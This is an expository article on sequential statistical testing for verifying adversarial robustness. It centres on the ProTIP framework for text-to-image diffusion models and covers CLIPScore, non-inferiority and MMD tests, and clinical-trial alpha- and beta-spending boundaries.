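# Sequential Testing with Early Stopping for the Statistical Verification of Adversarial Examples

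## Robustness as a probability, and why looking early breaks ordinary statistics

Statistical verification measures how well a machine-learning model withstands small changes to its input. A tester draws such changes at random, runs the model on each one, counts how often the output stays the same, and uses that count to infer how the model would handle changes that were not tested. In sequential testing, the tester examines the results as they come in and may stop as soon as they are conclusive, which is useful when each run of the model takes a lot of computation. But the textbook statistical guarantees apply to a sample size chosen beforehand, and they fail once the results help to decide when to stop.

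### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that breaks a model's output. For instance, an autonomous vehicle may misread a subtly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*). *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies typing errors in prompts for models that generate pictures from text. In one prompt, which describes a white dog playing with a red ball, a random insertion turns "dog" into "daog". The typo is an adversarial example if the pictures now fit the original sentence less well, and a harmless perturbation if they come out as before.

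Let h be a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label, and let x be an input with correct label y. A changed input x′ is a neighbour of x if the distance between them is at most some small ε. Mu and Lim count a neighbour as adversarial if h(x) = y but h(x′) ≠ y, so an input the model already misclassifies has no adversarial neighbours. Zhang and colleagues leave out the correct label and compare h(x′) with h(x). On their definition, a model that labels a stop sign a tree, and still does so under every perturbation, is perfectly robust. This definition measures only whether the model's label is stable, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

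Adversarial examples can arise without an adversary. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists experiments in which random noise fooled well-known image classifiers and a commercial image-recognition service. Sensor noise and human typing errors can also cause them.

### Does one exist, how near is it, and how common are they?

Robustness research has asked three different things about adversarial examples, and an answer to one of them is seldom an answer to another.

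The oldest question is whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of the input. Checking every neighbour is impossible because there are too many. Mu and Lim put the number for a single small greyscale image of a handwritten digit at over 10²⁰⁰. A tester can search with an attack algorithm, but a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, since a better attack might find one. Formal methods can sometimes prove that none exists, but if the proof fails, the question remains open.

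A tester may also ask how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Weng and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in general, so verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a radius within which they can prove that no adversarial example exists.

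Both of these questions concern the worst case. A single bad input among billions is enough to change the first answer from no to yes, and the distance to that input determines the second. Neither answer indicates how common bad inputs are, so the third question is what share of perturbations is adversarial. Zhang and colleagues argue that this share is the more practical quantity, because large models nearly always have some adversarial example and some risk is acceptable in real applications. That is reasonable for typing errors and sensor noise, but much less so for an attacker, who will deliberately search for a bad perturbation.

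### Robustness as an expectation

A share needs a population. The perturbation distribution P supplies it: a stated probability distribution from which the tester draws changed inputs. Write I(x′) = 1 if the output survives the change to x′, and I(x′) = 0 if it breaks. Probabilistic robustness is then the expected value of I:

R = E[I(X′)] = Σ P(x′) · I(x′), with X′ drawn from P.

For continuous inputs such as pixel values, an integral replaces the sum. Zhang and colleagues also describe R as a long-run frequency, the fraction of harmless perturbations in an endless series of independent draws.

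R depends on the distribution P as much as on the model. Suppose a prompt has only four possible typos, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the last two break the output. Then R is 0.80. If the four typos were equally likely, R would drop to 0.50, even though the model, the prompt and the list of typos are unchanged. So a value of R is close to meaningless unless P is reported with it.

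Choosing P takes judgement, especially for text. Zhang and colleagues alter a tenth of the words in a prompt, choosing at random among five kinds of error (insertion, substitution, swap, deletion and keyboard typo), and discard results whose meaning differs too much from the original. They need this last step because changing one letter can turn "ball" into "bell", and a model that then draws a bell has made no mistake. They measure the difference in meaning with a second neural network, so the population over which R averages depends partly on that network and the cut-off they choose.

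Suppose a tester wants to certify that at least 80% of perturbations are harmless, meaning that R reaches a target b = 0.8. Even if the certificate is correct, up to a fifth of perturbations may break the output, and the bound does not identify them or measure how bad the damage is. If R is exactly 0.8 and a user mistypes the prompt on ten independent occasions, the chance that at least one typo spoils the result is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The certificate also covers only one input and one distribution of perturbations, so R can differ for another prompt, or for the same prompt under a different model of how people mistype.

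### What the 5% refers to

Some verifiers compute such probabilities from the network's internals, so their guarantees don't depend on a random sample. PROVEN, by Weng and colleagues, bounds the output between two linear functions of the input and derives probability bounds from them. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) tightens bounds of this kind by splitting the problem into cases until it can reach a decision. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cuts the input space into boxes, proves as many as it can wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and adds up the boxes' probabilities to get a guaranteed interval.

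Sampling only requires running the model, and Wang and Tsiotras acknowledge that it works for arbitrary networks. But a sample may be unrepresentative by chance, which can lead to a wrong conclusion. Cox (1982), in *Statistical Significance Tests*, gives the general remedy, which is to measure and control the probability of a wrong conclusion.

A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two claims. The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data count strongly against it. Here the null hypothesis is that R is below 0.8, and rejecting it means issuing the certificate. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means certifying a model whose R is below 0.8. Its probability is α. A Type II error, with probability β, is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means not certifying a model whose R is 0.8 or more. Failing to reject the null hypothesis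 therefore doesn't show that the model is fragile, since the sample may have been too small.

The tester's error level δ = 0.05 is a ceiling on α, and it is easy to attach it to the wrong thing. "R is at least 0.8" is a claim about a model. R is a fixed number that nobody knows, and the claim is either true or false. "This procedure errs in at most 5% of uses" is a claim about a method, and the chance in it comes from the random draws. Zhang and colleagues blur the two when they state their verification target, in effect, as Pr(R ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ, which puts the probability on R itself. A Bayesian could give that formula a literal meaning by starting from a prior distribution over the possible values of R. With R as a long-run frequency, the formula works only as shorthand. The sample yields a lower bound L, and the guarantee is that

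Pr(L ≤ R) ≥ 1 − δ, whatever the value of R.

L varies from one sample to the next, and R stays put.

Mu and Lim object that a practical guarantee of this sort is a probability of a probability of a probability, and that each layer adds another parameter someone has to justify. They are right that such statements are hard to read, but b and δ serve different purposes. The parameter b is the amount of fragility the user will tolerate, while δ is the risk of an unlucky sample. Combining them into one number would hide which one the tester had relaxed.

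The share of certificates that are false can also differ from δ. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models fall just short of the target and 100 meet it. A test with α = 5% wrongly certifies about 45 of the 900. If it also detects half of the good models, it correctly certifies 50. Nearly half of the 95 certificates are then false, even though the test keeps to its error level.

### A sample of fixed size

The simplest route from a count to a lower bound is Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent draws of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R, and let R̂ be the sample mean. Then

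Pr(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the half-width of an interval around R̂ that contains R with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689. A certificate needs only the lower end of the interval, so a one-sided bound is enough, and ln(1/δ) ≈ 2.996 replaces ln(2/δ). The tester certifies when R̂ − ε is at least 0.8.

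| Draws n | Two-sided half-width | Harmless draws needed | One-sided half-width | Harmless draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 50 | 0.173 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 94 | 0.122 | 93 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 180 | 0.087 | 178 |

Halving the width takes four times as many draws. The inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for the most variable case, R = 0.5, and draws vary less when R is near 0.8 or 0.9. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which describes counts of yes/no outcomes, would require 87 harmless draws out of 100 for the certificate instead of 93. The higher threshold causes more Type II errors. For a model whose R is really 0.9, the one-sided Hoeffding rule at n = 100 withholds the certificate about 79% of the time, and the exact rule about 12%.

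### Looking more than once

Both rules assume that n was fixed before the first draw. Suppose instead that the tester applies the exact rule after 50 draws, when passing requires 45 harmless ones. If the model passes, the tester stops; otherwise, the tester continues to 100 draws and applies the rule again. For a model with R just below 0.8, each test alone issues a false certificate with probability just under 5%, but the chance that at least one does is about 7.7%. The chance is higher because a tester who stops after a lucky first 50 draws never makes the next 50, which would often have offset the luck.

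Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how fast this effect grows. In the standard case, the observations are normally distributed, the null hypothesis is true, and the analyst runs a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced points, stopping at the first significant result. The probability of a false positive is 14.2% after five looks, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, and 19.4% after ten, according to a table in Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Both figures come from the 1969 paper.

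Other work supports these figures. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulates 0.14 and 0.19. McPherson revisited the problem in a two-page note for clinicians in 1974, and Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, quote his result for ten looks as nearly 20%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, provides a more independent check with a new simulation. It generates 10,000 data sets with no treatment effect, tests each ten times, and finds a false positive rate of 19%.

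Ten independent tests would have produced false positives more often, with at least one in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of cases. The false positive rate grows more slowly with repeated looks because, as *Sequential Analysis* points out, successive looks share most of their data.

Robustness testing produces yes/no data, though, and for these the early figures are much lower. The table gives the probability of at least one false positive when the true proportion is one half and the analyst tests at the 5% level after every observation. The normal column and the first yes/no column come from Ludbrook, based on Armitage and his colleagues. The last column comes from a simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post written to reproduce the 1969 table.

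| Looks | Normal data | Yes/no data | Yes/no data, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.248 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.227 | 0.227 |

The low figure at ten looks is simple to verify by hand. No outcome is extreme enough to reject with fewer than six observations, because even five identical results have a two-sided probability of 2/32, or 6.25%. A false positive can occur within ten draws in only two ways. Either the first six results agree (probability 2/64), or exactly one of the first nine differs from the rest and it falls among the first six (12/512). These probabilities sum to 0.055. Ten looks at ten single yes/no draws are therefore nearly harmless, whereas ten looks spread over several hundred draws give a false positive rate much closer to the one in the normal column. The rate depends on how much data arrives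 between looks as well as on the number of looks.

In Pocock's table, the error reaches 0.53 after 1,000 looks and approaches 1 as the number of looks grows, so an analyst who keeps looking will eventually find a significant result.

Hoeffding's inequality has the same problem. It limits the probability of a miss to δ at each separate n, but misses can add up across k looks, so it guarantees only an error of at most kδ. In practice the bound is conservative, so the problem takes a while to appear. At R just below 0.8, the one-sided rule wrongly certifies at n = 100 in fewer than one case in a thousand, which leaves room for many extra looks before the true error passes 5%. But that slack depends on R, which the tester does not know, and it eventually runs out because the half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n while the largest chance deviations of the sample mean shrink slightly more slowly.

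### Two bills to pay

A sample size that depends on the data seen so far is a stopping time, and a valid early-stopping method must still keep its error level when sampling ends at such a time. The extra mathematics is worthwhile because testing a generative model requires sampling at two levels. The model gives different outputs for the same prompt, so one picture from the misspelt prompt and one from the original provide very little evidence. An inner test uses many outputs to label a single perturbation as adversarial or harmless, and an outer test uses many such labels to draw a conclusion about R.

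If each label takes 30 pictures and the certificate takes 100 labels, the tester has to generate 3,000 pictures for one prompt, not counting those from the unchanged prompt. If early stopping halves both the average number of pictures per label and the average number of labels, the total falls to about 750 on average. Zhang and colleagues stop early at both levels, using interim analyses for the inner test and a variant of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every stopping time for the outer one.

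## Deciding whether a perturbation is adversarial when outputs are random

One run of a classifier on the changed input is enough to tell whether the label has changed. But an image generator starts each picture from random noise, so two pictures of a white dog will differ whether or not the second prompt contained a typo. The typo may change the distribution of pictures, or how often the model produces each kind, which the tester can observe only through samples.

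### ProTIP's definition and its two loops

Zhang and colleagues built the ProTIP framework to verify the robustness of text-to-image diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. They applied it to the open models Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, with prompts taken from the captions in MS-COCO, a large photograph dataset. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) lists no other framework for verifying the robustness of such models, and attributes this largely to the difficulty of specifying what to verify.

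ProTIP runs the inner and outer tests as nested loops. The outer loop draws a prompt with random typos and checks that it keeps the original meaning. The inner loop generates pictures from that prompt in up to five batches and tests after each batch whether they fit the original prompt less well than pictures generated from the original prompt. The outer loop ends when a lower bound on R reaches the target b or the budget runs out.

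The check on meaning relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that convert texts and pictures into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar vectors. Let T(x) be the vector of the original prompt. ProTIP keeps a perturbed prompt x′ only if the similarity between T(x) and T(x′) is at least some threshold γ. R is still the expected value of I, taken over the prompts that pass. With Y for the picture, ProTIP defines

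I(x′) = 1 if Pr(Y | x′) = Pr(Y | x), and 0 otherwise.

The output survives only if the two distributions of pictures are identical.

ProTIP's filter may make the model look more robust than it is. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes an attack on Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts. The attack searches for changes of a few characters that make the prompt's vector as different as possible from the original, expecting the images to stop matching the caption. ProTIP discards perturbations whose vectors differ too much from the original. Some of these change the meaning, as replacing "ball" with "bell" does, but others may be typos that confuse the encoder, which a robustness test should count as failures. The number of failures discarded this way depends on γ.

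### From pictures to scores

Nobody can write down Pr(Y | x) for a diffusion model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tests for comparing two samples perform badly on data with as many dimensions as images. They therefore reduce each picture y to a single number:

CLIPScore(x, y) = max(100 · cos(T(x), V(y)), 0).

Here V(y) is CLIP's vector for the picture, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score compares each picture from either prompt with the original text x. If the misspelling "daog" causes the model to leave out the dog, the pictures from the misspelt prompt should score lower.

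The inner test compares the two groups of scores. Its null hypothesis is that they do not differ, and its alternative is that the scores are lower after the perturbation. ProTIP labels x′ adversarial if the test rejects the null hypothesis and harmless otherwise. The framework can use any suitable test, such as a t-test, which compares averages, or a u-test, which compares ranks and does not need normally distributed scores.

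The two errors therefore swap the roles they have in the outer test. A Type I error in the inner test counts a harmless typo as adversarial, which is the safer mistake because it lowers the estimate of R. A Type II error counts an adversarial typo as harmless.

The evidence for the score comes mainly from photographs. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *CLIPScore* to grade captions without a reference caption. On a set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.512, where 1 would mean the same ordering, compared with 0.501 for the best earlier metric. They also tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle". It scored the correct caption higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments varied the caption for a real photograph, which is a somewhat different task from ProTIP's,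 where the caption is fixed and a generated picture varies.

Experiments summarised in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) also found that CLIP's image encoder favours larger objects and its text encoder favours objects that come first in a description. In the prompt "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass", the dog comes before the ball and is likely to be larger in the image, so a typo that makes the ball disappear might lower the score only a little.

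### Where the definition and the test disagree

The definition counts a typo as adversarial even if it shifts the distribution of pictures too slightly for any viewer to notice. Nearly every typo changes the text vector a little, and the pictures depend on that vector, so the distributions with and without the typo must very rarely be exactly equal. R, as defined, is therefore probably close to zero for every prompt and every model. The test gives a more useful result only because a small sample can't detect a tiny shift. With enough pictures, it would label these typos adversarial too.

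A perturbation can also change the pictures without changing their average score. Suppose every picture from the original prompt scores 30, while half of those from the misspelt prompt score 25 and half score 35. Half the pictures have become worse, but both averages are 30, so a t-test does not detect the change. A u-test misses it too, because a picture from the second group is as likely to rank above one from the first as below it.

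Something similar can happen when the prompt doesn't specify a detail. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows that replacing a Latin letter with a look-alike from another script can give the images the look of a different culture. If the prompt doesn't mention a culture, the images from the original and changed prompts may match it equally well. ProTIP's insertions use only the 26 English letters, so its perturbation distribution excludes these look-alikes, but a misspelling could shift an unstated detail in the same way.

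Finally, a perturbation might raise the score. The inner test checks only for a drop, so it will nearly always label such a perturbation harmless, although the definition counts it as adversarial. If the pictures fit the prompt better, the test is right and the definition is too strict. But a higher score need not mean a better picture. *Scendi Score* (2024) demonstrates that CLIP can respond more to words written inside an image than to what the image shows. If a typo led the model to paint the word "dog" on the grass, the score could rise as the picture got worse. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that tiny adversarial changes to pixels gave images of pure noise a higher score than the output of a strong image-editing model. Those changes were deliberate, and a typo is much less likely to produce them by chance.

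Zhang and colleagues concede that the score is imperfect, but reply that it generally agrees with human judgement, that it is common in research on these models, and that anyone can replace it with a better metric without changing the statistics. It remains common. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), for example, also measures robustness by comparing CLIP scores before and after a perturbation. Their reply is a fair answer to complaints about CLIP's preferences, but it does not address the shift that leaves the mean unchanged, which could happen with any score, or the way the inner test treats a lack of evidence.

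### Failing to find a difference

ProTIP labels a perturbation harmless, setting I(x′) = 1, when it accepts the null hypothesis of no difference. But as with the outer test, a failure to reject may only mean that the sample was too small. Zhang and colleagues design their test to have a 70% chance of detecting a fall of half a standard deviation in the score. The test therefore labels a typo with exactly that effect harmless about 30% of the time, and a typo with a smaller effect more often.

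The usual remedy is a non-inferiority test. The tester states a margin m, the largest fall in the mean score that still counts as harmless, and makes "the fall is at least m" the null hypothesis. A perturbation is then harmless only if the data reject a harmful fall. In a simple case with n pictures from each prompt and a known standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between the means is √(2/n) standard deviations. At the 5% level the two rules are:

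- Equality test: label the typo harmless unless the observed fall exceeds 1.645 · √(2/n).
- Non-inferiority test: label it harmless only if the observed fall is below m − 1.645 · √(2/n).

The table gives each rule's chance of labelling a perturbation harmless when m = 0.5. All falls are in standard deviations, and the calculations assume normally distributed data and a single look.

| Pictures per prompt | True fall | Equality test | Non-inferiority test |
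|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 95% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 88% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 70% | 5% |
| 50 | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 74% | 44% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 200 | 0 | 95% | over 99% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 36% | 91% |
| 200 | 0.5 | under 1% | 5% |

Suppose every typo lowers the mean score by 0.2 standard deviations. With 10 pictures per prompt, the equality test labels 88% of typos harmless on average, which is enough for a certificate that R is at least 80%. With 200 pictures, it labels only 36% harmless. Using fewer pictures thus makes the same model look more robust. Under the non-inferiority test, using fewer pictures makes the model look more fragile, and a typo that lowers the mean score by 0.5 standard deviations or more never has more than a 5% chance of being labeled harmless.

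This also affects how Zhang and colleagues check their method. They approximate the true R by generating pictures for each perturbation until the distribution of scores stops visibly changing, then apply the same kind of equality test. Agreement with this benchmark suggests that ProTIP's sampling works as intended, but it can't validate the definition, because the benchmark's labels would become stricter with more pictures.

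With 50 pictures per prompt, the non-inferiority test withholds the harmless label from a fifth of the typos that have no effect, so good models need more pictures to pass. Someone also has to choose m, and a margin of half a standard deviation of a CLIP score is hard for a user to interpret until people have looked at pictures on either side of it. A tester who also worries about rises in the score can use an equivalence test, which requires the difference to lie between −m and m.

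### Tests that use more than a mean

Tests that compare whole distributions can detect changes in spread that a margin on the mean score still misses, such as a change from 30 to an even mix of 25 and 35. An estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions, becomes such a test once it has a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set MMD aside because it measures a distance and is not itself a test, but *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (Balsubramani and Ramdas, 2016) constructs an MMD test that can stop early.

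Let A be a random output for the original prompt and B one for the changed prompt, either as a score or as a vector. Then

MMD = sup over f of ( E[f(A)] − E[f(B)] ),

the largest gap in average value that any function f from a certain family can produce. A kernel k, which measures the similarity of two outputs, determines the family. With the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/w²), where w is a chosen width, the MMD is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive whenever they differ. To estimate it, the tester takes two outputs from each prompt and computes

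h = k(a₁, a₂) + k(b₁, b₂) − k(a₁, b₂) − k(a₂, b₁).

The first two terms measure similarity within each group, and the last two measure similarity between the groups. On average, h equals the squared MMD. We use w = 5 for the scores above. Two original outputs always agree, so their similarity is 1. Two changed outputs agree half the time and otherwise differ by 10, so their average similarity is 0.509. An original and a changed output always differ by 5, so their similarity is 0.368. The average of h is therefore 1 + 0.509 − 2 · 0.368, or about 0.77, which gives the test a clear difference to detect even though the two means are equal.

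Balsubramani and Ramdas add up successive values of h and reject equality when the sum crosses a boundary that grows slightly faster than √n. For the related problem of comparing two means, they prove that the expected stopping time is proportional to the sample size one would choose for an equivalent fixed test if the true difference were known. In their simulations of that problem with ten-dimensional data, however, halving the difference required about sixteen times as many observations, whereas a comparison of one-dimensional averages needs about four times as many. The constants they recommend for everyday use keep the Type I error only approximately at α, and strict control requires a higher boundary.

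A fixed kernel may measure similarity between images poorly. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points to kernels built from neural networks and trained to maximize the test's power on image data. Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, have a network learn the whole comparison as the data arrive. The network g assigns each output a number strictly between −½ and ½. A running product starts at 1, and each new pair (a, b), with one output from each distribution, multiplies it by 1 + g(a) − g(b). Since the network has trained only on earlier batches, the average factor is exactly 1 if the two distributions are equal, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 0.05, the test rejects equality when the product reaches 20, which would take nine pairs if each multiplied it by 1.4.

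In one experiment, they adapted ResNet50, an image classifier, to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They then created adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts a picture's pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The null hypothesis was that the ten numbers in the classifier's last layer have the same distribution for original and altered pictures. They ran the comparison 100 times with batches of 64 pairs. Their test gained power faster than two other sequential tests until it detected the attack in 60% of runs. Then one of those tests, Seq-IT, overtook it and reached full power first. A classifier-based test with a fixed sample size did best on small samples but lost its lead as the data grew.

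The test can certify only a lack of robustness, although Pandeva and colleagues present it as a way of certifying robustness. If the distributions are equal, it usually runs until the data end without reaching a verdict. Equal distributions would not show that a classifier is robust, either. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the attack makes the classifier call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, with the same confidence as before. The distribution of outputs is unchanged, yet every prediction is now wrong. For classifiers, comparing each picture's label before and after the change is simpler and closer to what the user cares about. An image generator's outputs have no such pairing, and for a single prompt the two distributions are the right things to compare. The obstacle there is the amount of data the test needs, since a single batch of 64 pictures already exceeds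 the maximum of about 59 per prompt that ProTIP's design allows.

More powerful tests also make exact equality a worse standard, because they detect imperceptible shifts sooner. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, add a tolerance ε to the learned test. They divide each factor by exp(ε), so that the total tends to grow only if the distributions differ by more than ε. To choose ε, they measured how far the toxicity scores of Llama 3, a language model, moved when they changed only its sampling settings, and took that distance, 0.0038, as a change an auditor could accept. At low tolerances the test flagged all five retrained versions of the model in every run of 4,000 samples, and it stopped flagging them as ε rose past their distances from the original. An auditor of image generators might similarly set ε to the distance between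 the pictures generated for a prompt and those generated for a careful paraphrase.

The tolerance fixes the definition, but the null hypothesis is still that the difference is at most ε, so failing to reject it does not show that a perturbation is harmless. Showing that requires an upper bound on the distance between the perturbed and original output distributions. A fixed, bounded kernel can provide one, since the error of an MMD estimate has known bounds in both directions. A learned test provides only a lower bound, because a better network might find a difference that the current one missed.

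## Stopping for efficacy and stopping for futility

ProTIP's inner test is a group sequential test, a method that statisticians developed for clinical trials. The researcher fixes a maximum sample size, splits it into a few groups, and analyses all the data so far each time a group is complete. Each analysis has an upper and a lower boundary. If the test statistic reaches the upper boundary, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and stops for efficacy. If it drops to the lower boundary, the researcher stops for futility without rejecting the null hypothesis. Otherwise, the researcher collects the next group. The boundaries meet at the last analysis, so the test always ends with a decision.

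### Looks in a clinical trial

Pocock (1977), in *Group sequential methods in design and analysis of clinical-trials*, argued that a fixed sample size is hard to justify ethically when patients enter a trial one after another. Because analysing the data after every patient, as in Wald's earlier sequential test, is often impractical, he proposed analysing them a few times during the trial.

DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, describe how such a plan worked in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. A monitoring board planned seven looks at the death rates. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. The board debated the decision at length, partly because stopping meant that nobody would learn whether the drug still helped after five years.

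A program that tests an image generator has a simpler reason to stop early, to save computation. The settings that Zhang and colleagues publish with their code use 50 denoising steps per picture and a new batch of 12 pictures per look.

### Sharing the Type I error among the looks

Let D be the observed difference between two group means after look k, n the number of observations per group so far, and σ the standard deviation of one observation. The test statistic is

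Z_k = D / (σ · √(2/n)).

If the null hypothesis is true, each Z_k has a standard normal distribution, and a one-sided 5% test with a single look rejects when Z reaches 1.645. With several looks, the threshold has to be higher, by an amount that depends on the correlation between looks. This correlation is √(n_j/n_k) for an earlier look j and a later look k, because the later analysis includes the earlier data. With equal group sizes, the first two looks have a correlation of √(1/2), or about 0.71.

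Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, turned this into a general recipe. Let t be the information fraction, here the share of the maximum sample collected so far. An alpha-spending function α(t) states how much Type I error the test may have used by then. It starts at α(0) = 0, never decreases, and ends at α(1) = α. The upper boundaries c₁, c₂ and so on then follow one at a time. Under the null hypothesis,

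Pr(Z₁ ≥ c₁) = α(t₁),

Pr(Z₁ < c₁, …, Z_{k−1} < c_{k−1}, Z_k ≥ c_k) = α(t_k) − α(t_{k−1}).

A test can cross its upper boundary for the first time at only one look, so the probabilities of a first crossing at each look add up to α(1), the error level the researcher wanted.

ProTIP uses the function α(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t) with α = 0.05 and five equal groups. At the first look, t = 0.2 and α(0.2) = 0.05 · ln(1.344) = 0.0148. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.176 with that probability, so c₁ = 2.176. At the second look, α(0.4) = 0.0262, which leaves 0.0114 for that look, and numerical integration gives c₂ = 2.144. The probability that Z₂ exceeds 2.144 is 0.0160. The extra 0.0046 comes from cases in which the test has already stopped at the first look, and is already included in the 0.0148. A Bonferroni correction does not account for this overlap and gives each of the five looks 1%, which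 requires a threshold of 2.326 at every look.

Each boundary depends only on the present and past looks, so the researcher does not have to fix the number or timing of later ones. The heart trial had shown the need for this flexibility, because its board met by the calendar and the number of deaths between meetings varied, although the boundaries assumed equal steps. It also helps if a graphics card produces 16 pictures in the first batch instead of 12. With a maximum of 60 per prompt, t is then 0.267, and the first look may spend 0.0189.

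However, the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. DeMets and Lan cite work by Proschan and colleagues showing that an analyst who timed the looks to raise the error rate as much as possible could double it, although the possible increase is much smaller with the usual spending functions. A program that looks after every twelfth picture avoids this problem because its schedule is fixed in advance.

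### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

Pocock's original boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k. Lan and DeMets found spending functions that closely reproduce both, and also tried spending the error evenly over time. Their boundaries for five looks at a one-sided 5% level are:

| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
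|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Pocock-type spending | 2.18 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| Even spending | 2.33 | 2.22 | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type spending | 4.23 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 1.74 |

ProTIP's boundaries are those of the second row.

An O'Brien–Fleming test rarely stops at the first look, but its last threshold is close to the 1.645 used in a single-look test. It therefore needs almost no additional data to keep its power, the probability of detecting a real effect. A Pocock test stops sooner when the effect is large, but its maximum sample size is larger. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example with three looks, 90% power and a one-sided level of 2.5%. The maximum sample size is 1.151 times that of a fixed test for the Pocock test and 1.016 times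 for the O'Brien–Fleming test.

*Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) reports that O'Brien–Fleming spending is the most common choice for trials with one endpoint. Its advantage there is that a trial can stop on little data only if the observed effect is large. DeMets and Lan add that the first patients in a trial may not resemble later ones. Neither reason matters much for an image generator. Pictures from a fixed prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so the first batch is as representative as the last, and a false alarm about one typo does little harm. ProTIP's Pocock-type spending is reasonable, but it increases the maximum sample size, which affects the calculated saving from early stopping.

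The choice of spending can also change a test's conclusion. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied both kinds of spending to the data of a finished trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The O'Brien–Fleming design required 702 patients and would have continued past both interim looks, while the Pocock design required 838 and would have stopped for futility at the second.

### Spending the Type II error

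An upper boundary alone does not reduce the average sample size when there is no effect. In the three-look Pocock example, a test without futility stopping uses on average 1.139 times the sample size of a fixed-sample test if the null hypothesis is true, because it almost always reaches the final look. The null hypothesis is usually true in robustness testing, since most perturbations are harmless to a good model, so futility stopping has to provide most of the saving in samples.

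The most cautious futility rule stops only when no remaining data could make the result significant. A bolder one stops when conditional power, the chance of a significant result given the data so far, drops below some level. Beta spending instead controls the Type II error directly. The researcher names an effect the test should detect and a total Type II error β, and a function β(t) shares out β as α(t) does α. If the effect has exactly the named size, the lower boundary a_k satisfies

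Pr(a_i < Z_i < c_i at every earlier look i, and Z_k ≤ a_k) = β(t_k) − β(t_{k−1}).

*Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) gives this equation. It includes the upper boundaries because a test that has stopped for efficacy can no longer make a Type II error.

ProTIP's named effect is a fall of half a standard deviation in the CLIP score, with β = 0.3. Its beta-spending function has the same form as its alpha-spending function, so the amount of β spent at the first look is 0.3 · ln(1.344) = 0.0886. With about 12 pictures per prompt, a fall of half a standard deviation gives Z₁ a mean of about 1.204. A normal variable with that mean and a standard deviation of 1 lies below −0.145 with probability 0.0886, so a₁ = −0.145. The later boundaries again require numerical integration. The software sets the maximum sample size so that the lower boundary meets the upper one at the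 last look.

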